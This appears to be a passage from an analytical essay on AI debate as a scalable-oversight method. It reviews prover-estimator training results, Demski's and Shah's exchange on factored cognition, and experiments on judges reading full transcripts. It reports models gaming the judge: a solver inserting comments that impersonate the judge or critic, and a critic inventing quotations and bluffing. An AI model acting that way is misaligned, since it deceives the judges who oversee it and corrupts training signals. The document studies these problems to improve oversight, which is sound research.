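Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and checked each final claim several times.

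Over up to 100 rounds of training, the researchers updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, following the theory, in which the estimator adapts to the prover. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

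In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the second was not directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could see the passage. Even an accurate verdict on the last claim in such a debate provides almost no evidence about the main claim.

Guan and Hou's results can't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural and not due to model size. They argue that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice, but their prover barely changed, so the experiment doesn't show what the rewards would have taught it. The models also couldn't split claims sensibly, which means they weren't playing the game that the theory describes. Guan and Hou themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They also kept the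 trees shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test the problem that the protocol was designed to solve.

The training rewards also differed from the protocol's. The researchers trained the estimator directly on the larger models' labels for subclaims, using the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. They also rewarded the prover for arguments that led to correct answers. In the protocol, both debaters have to learn from the debate's own payoffs, and a human gives a verdict only at the last step. The models failed even with this extra help, probably because they were so weak. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure the judge's labels are reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training it together with the prover and testing both on hidden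 flaws.

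## Letting the judge see the whole debate

Prover–estimator debate still ends with a person ruling on one small claim. The judge could instead read the whole debate, as judges do in most experiments with language models. The judge would then see the relevant definitions and objections, but would also be exposed to all the debaters' attempts to persuade.

### From one step to the full transcript

Ought's participants saw one step each, and in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, people judge only the final sub-problem. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, by contrast, Barnes and colleagues gave the judge all the rounds in one document, though the earlier rounds were there only to explain the last. Debaters could also label a passage and refer to it later as "(3)", and the judge could trust that the label stood for exactly that text. If a debate stopped early because the debaters had conceded every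 objection, the team told the judge to assume that the remaining claims had no obvious flaw.

In the 2018 proposal, the judge sees the question, both answers and every statement. Most experiments with language models follow this design. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, judges read several rounds of argument about a story they could not see, then chose between two answers.

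Even a judge who reads the whole debate sees only a small part of the argument, because the debate follows a single path through the tree. If claims split into two subclaims at each of 20 levels, the transcript would contain about 40 of the tree's roughly two million claims.

### Demski's case for debate without a tree

The hypothesis that questions break into parts that people can check separately is called factored cognition. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argues that debate might work even if this hypothesis is false. The argument runs as follows:

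1. If a proposal is bad, some explanation would convince the judge that it is bad. Demski calls this explanation a defeater.
2. Bad arguments have defeaters too. A misleading defeater therefore has a defeater of its own, and so on at every level.
3. After each turn, the judge assesses the new contribution as if nothing would defeat it. A debater who seems to defeat the previous argument gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding costs nothing.
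4. The debate usually continues after each turn.
5. Against an honest opponent, a misleading defeater therefore gains 1 point and probably loses 2 on the next turn. Conceding is better, so if both debaters are honest, neither gains by lying.

The penalty must be larger than the gain. If the debate ends after any given turn with probability p, a misleading defeater earns 1 − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the penalty were only 1 point, the defeater would earn p points on average, so a losing debater would always do slightly better by lying and hoping to have the last word.

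In Demski's example, someone who has found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. One debater suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first debater replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second debater concedes. The debaters have not broken the question into parts, and the remark about the friend would mean little to a judge who had not read the objection about moving.

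Demski's version gives up much of the power of recursive debate. Ordinary debate can answer questions in PSPACE because the judge provisionally accepts claims about computations too large to check, assuming that at least one debater is honest. Demski's judge doesn't make that assumption and assesses every contribution on its merits. Demski thinks this limits the method to something like NP, where every correct answer has a proof short enough to check. The later rounds protect the judge from manipulation but don't let the judge settle questions beyond that limit.

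### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah replied that Demski's premises imply a tree after all. Shah distinguishes two versions of factored cognition. In the strong version, a person can split any question into subquestions and combine the answers. The weak version requires only that a suitable tree exists for every question with a correct answer. A person must be able to verify each leaf, and each higher answer given the answers below it, and must never accept a wrong answer when the answers below it are right. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters can find the tree. Shah's argument for it has these steps:

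1. Every dishonest argument has a defeater, as Demski assumes.
2. The debaters can find a defeater if one exists.
3. Take a correct answer A. If the judge can check A directly, or the opponent has no objection, the tree ends there.
4. Otherwise, let B be the opponent's best objection. B is misleading because A is correct, so B has a defeater, C.
5. Build a tree in the same way for the claim that C defeats B, and continue until no objections remain.
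6. Every correct answer therefore has a tree of objections and replies that supports it.

Demski rejected step 4 because an objection to a correct answer can be fair. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. The answer "fish" is correct, but "you have given no reason to believe that" is a good objection with no defeater. A tree that records who objected and who conceded therefore cannot establish what Plato ate.

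Step 3 also adds a claim to the tree that no person can verify, which is that the opponent has no better objection. Shah answered that this claim is true if both debaters play perfectly, and restated the hypothesis to let the judge take such claims on trust. But the original hypothesis required a person to verify every leaf.

Shah later explained that the argument relied on defining an honest answer as one supported by arguments that eventually have no defeaters. Under that definition, the tree may exist, but only for answers that debate could already justify. According to Demski's summary of the exchange, Shah conceded that the premises do not seem to imply weak factored cognition.

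Even where Shah's tree exists, its steps may be impossible to judge in isolation. At each node, the judge must decide whether one statement defeats another. In the kitten example, the judge needs the suggestion, the objection and the reply to decide this, and the construction doesn't limit how much of a longer exchange the judge would have to read.

### Arguments that never end

Shah's argument also requires the tree to be finite. If it is, and the opponent has to dispute something in it, each round moves the debate one level closer to a leaf. The judge eventually verifies a leaf, and the honest debater wins.

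In Demski's counterexample, a debater claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the debater can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. Each sum follows correctly from the next. Anyone can immediately reject these sums, but in an unfamiliar subject the judge would keep waiting for a simpler claim that never comes. The honest argument that 2 + 2 = 4 may be short, but this doesn't help if the rules let the dishonest debater keep the discussion on the endless argument. Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

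A limit on the number of rounds stops the regress, but some honest arguments would need more rounds than the limit allows. Shah thought that presumably not every question has a verifiable tree within some fixed maximum depth.

Demski's own scheme has a similar problem if honest arguments also have convincing rebuttals. Each debater can then always answer the other, so the outcome depends on who speaks last. Shah pointed out that no scoring rule could make honesty the only stable strategy in that case, since nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The 2-point penalty might also protect liars, because a debater who corrects a lie gains 1 point but loses 2 if the liar finds a convincing reply. Staying silent is therefore better if the chance of such a reply is above one half.

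Shah concluded that at least some honest arguments must have no convincing rebuttal. Demski was reluctant to assume this, because people may be so easy to manipulate that every argument has a convincing reply. Demski hoped instead that AI systems would find misleading replies harder to discover during training, but admitted that it would be difficult to be confident of this. Demski ended up with less confidence in debate, and also conceded that the unequal scoring helps only under odd assumptions that make debate as a whole look doomed.

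A weaker version of Demski's main idea still holds. Debate could reward honesty even if its steps can't be checked separately, provided that judges recognise good rebuttals when they read them in context and some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal. Neither condition follows from theory, so researchers have to test whether real judges and arguments meet them.

### What the extra text costs

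The transcript of a recursive debate is fairly short. Under the 2019 rules, each round has two arguments and two sets of objections, each of at most 250 characters. Twenty rounds therefore contain at most 20,000 characters, or about 3,300 words. A judge reading 240 words a minute would need about 14 minutes, somewhat more than the ten minutes that OpenAI's team allowed. The work under dispute can be much longer. Kenton and colleagues note that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can contain millions of tokens (words or parts of words), which no person could read for every training example.

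A judge can read a whole debate and still have trouble following it. In the free-form physics debates, judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Barnes and colleagues report that dishonest debaters often took control of the "narrative flow" and steered it away from the weak parts of their case. The team introduced recursion largely to stop this.

A judge who has read everything may also give weight to points that should no longer matter. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that if the opponent has made another point that is emotionally convincing, the judge may keep believing it. They also discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Isolation should reduce both problems, since a judge who sees only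 two lines of a proof may not know which side benefits if the second line follows from the first.

### Training with a judge who reads everything

In the largest recent test of such a judge, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model to act as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout training. It read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic received the rest, so the critic gained by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. In a comparison run without a critic, the judge read only the problem and the solution.

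Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy. The stability matters more than this small gain, because developers who don't know the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

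Much of what misled the judge in the run without a critic had nothing to do with mathematics. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver did not develop these habits. But the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, use bold type and capitals, and, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, demand that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws.

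Another set of runs used a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning switched off and its answers limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began bluffing and routinely invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding a reply made no difference.

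This judge ruled on the final answer, not on the disputed step. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so a judge who learns of a flaw may have to solve the problem to know how to vote. Kenton and colleagues point out that solving the problem is much harder than confirming a local mistake, and that this loses some of the advantage debate has in theory. However, a judge can see the whole debate without having to rule on the final answer. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, judges could read all the rounds but had to decide only the last one.

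Kenton and colleagues also had the solver write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary run without a critic, then fell quickly. They suspect the format took some of the solver's effort away from the mathematics. The judge still read all the steps together, so this did not test whether steps can be judged in isolation.

### Reading with and without rebuttals

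Elasky and colleagues did no training. They compared a judge's verdicts with known answers to measure how much each part of a transcript helps the judge. After the critic's opening statement, the full debates had rounds of rebuttals in which both sides wrote at the same time. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, removing these rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99% of the time.

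*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of subject and models. Its measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A judge who approved every answer might be right 61% of the time but score only 0.38.

| Subject, with solver and judge | Solution only | Solution and solver's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
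|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
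| Code, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Extra text from one side could make the judge perform worse. In all three mathematics pairings, the judge scored 7 to 11 points lower after reading the solver's defence than after reading the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that these defences led judges to agree with wrong answers. Rebuttals changed the score by no more than 2 points in seven of the eight rows, and lowered it by 5 points in the other.

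Judges scored higher after a full debate than after the solver's one-sided defence in seven of the eight rows, but the gain was statistically significant in only five. One of those five, gpt-oss on mathematics, is a weak success. Its judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.750 after reading only the solution, so the debate only avoided the drop in score that the one-sided defence caused.

Judges may also have relied too heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would account for some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just approved the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check for themselves. In the original study, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution in reaching 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts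 without a critic, and 16 to 31% with one.

The critic in these experiments could agree with the solver and was not trained to win. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was a grader with extra steps, not adversarial debate. The difference may explain why rebuttals added so little here but helped the weakened judge at Google DeepMind. The critic there was rewarded for attacking every solution and often made things up, and a reply is most useful when the first objection may be false.

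Neither study compares a judge who sees one isolated step with a judge who sees the full transcript, since even the judges who saw the least had the whole problem and solution. Experiments on grading proofs come closer. In those, models generally did best when they saw a step and the premises it relies on, rather than the step alone or the entire proof. But no opponent was disputing those proofs. A direct test would ask three separate groups of judges to rule on the last disputed step in the same finished debates. One group would see only that step, another would also see the definitions and premises it uses, and a third would see every round.
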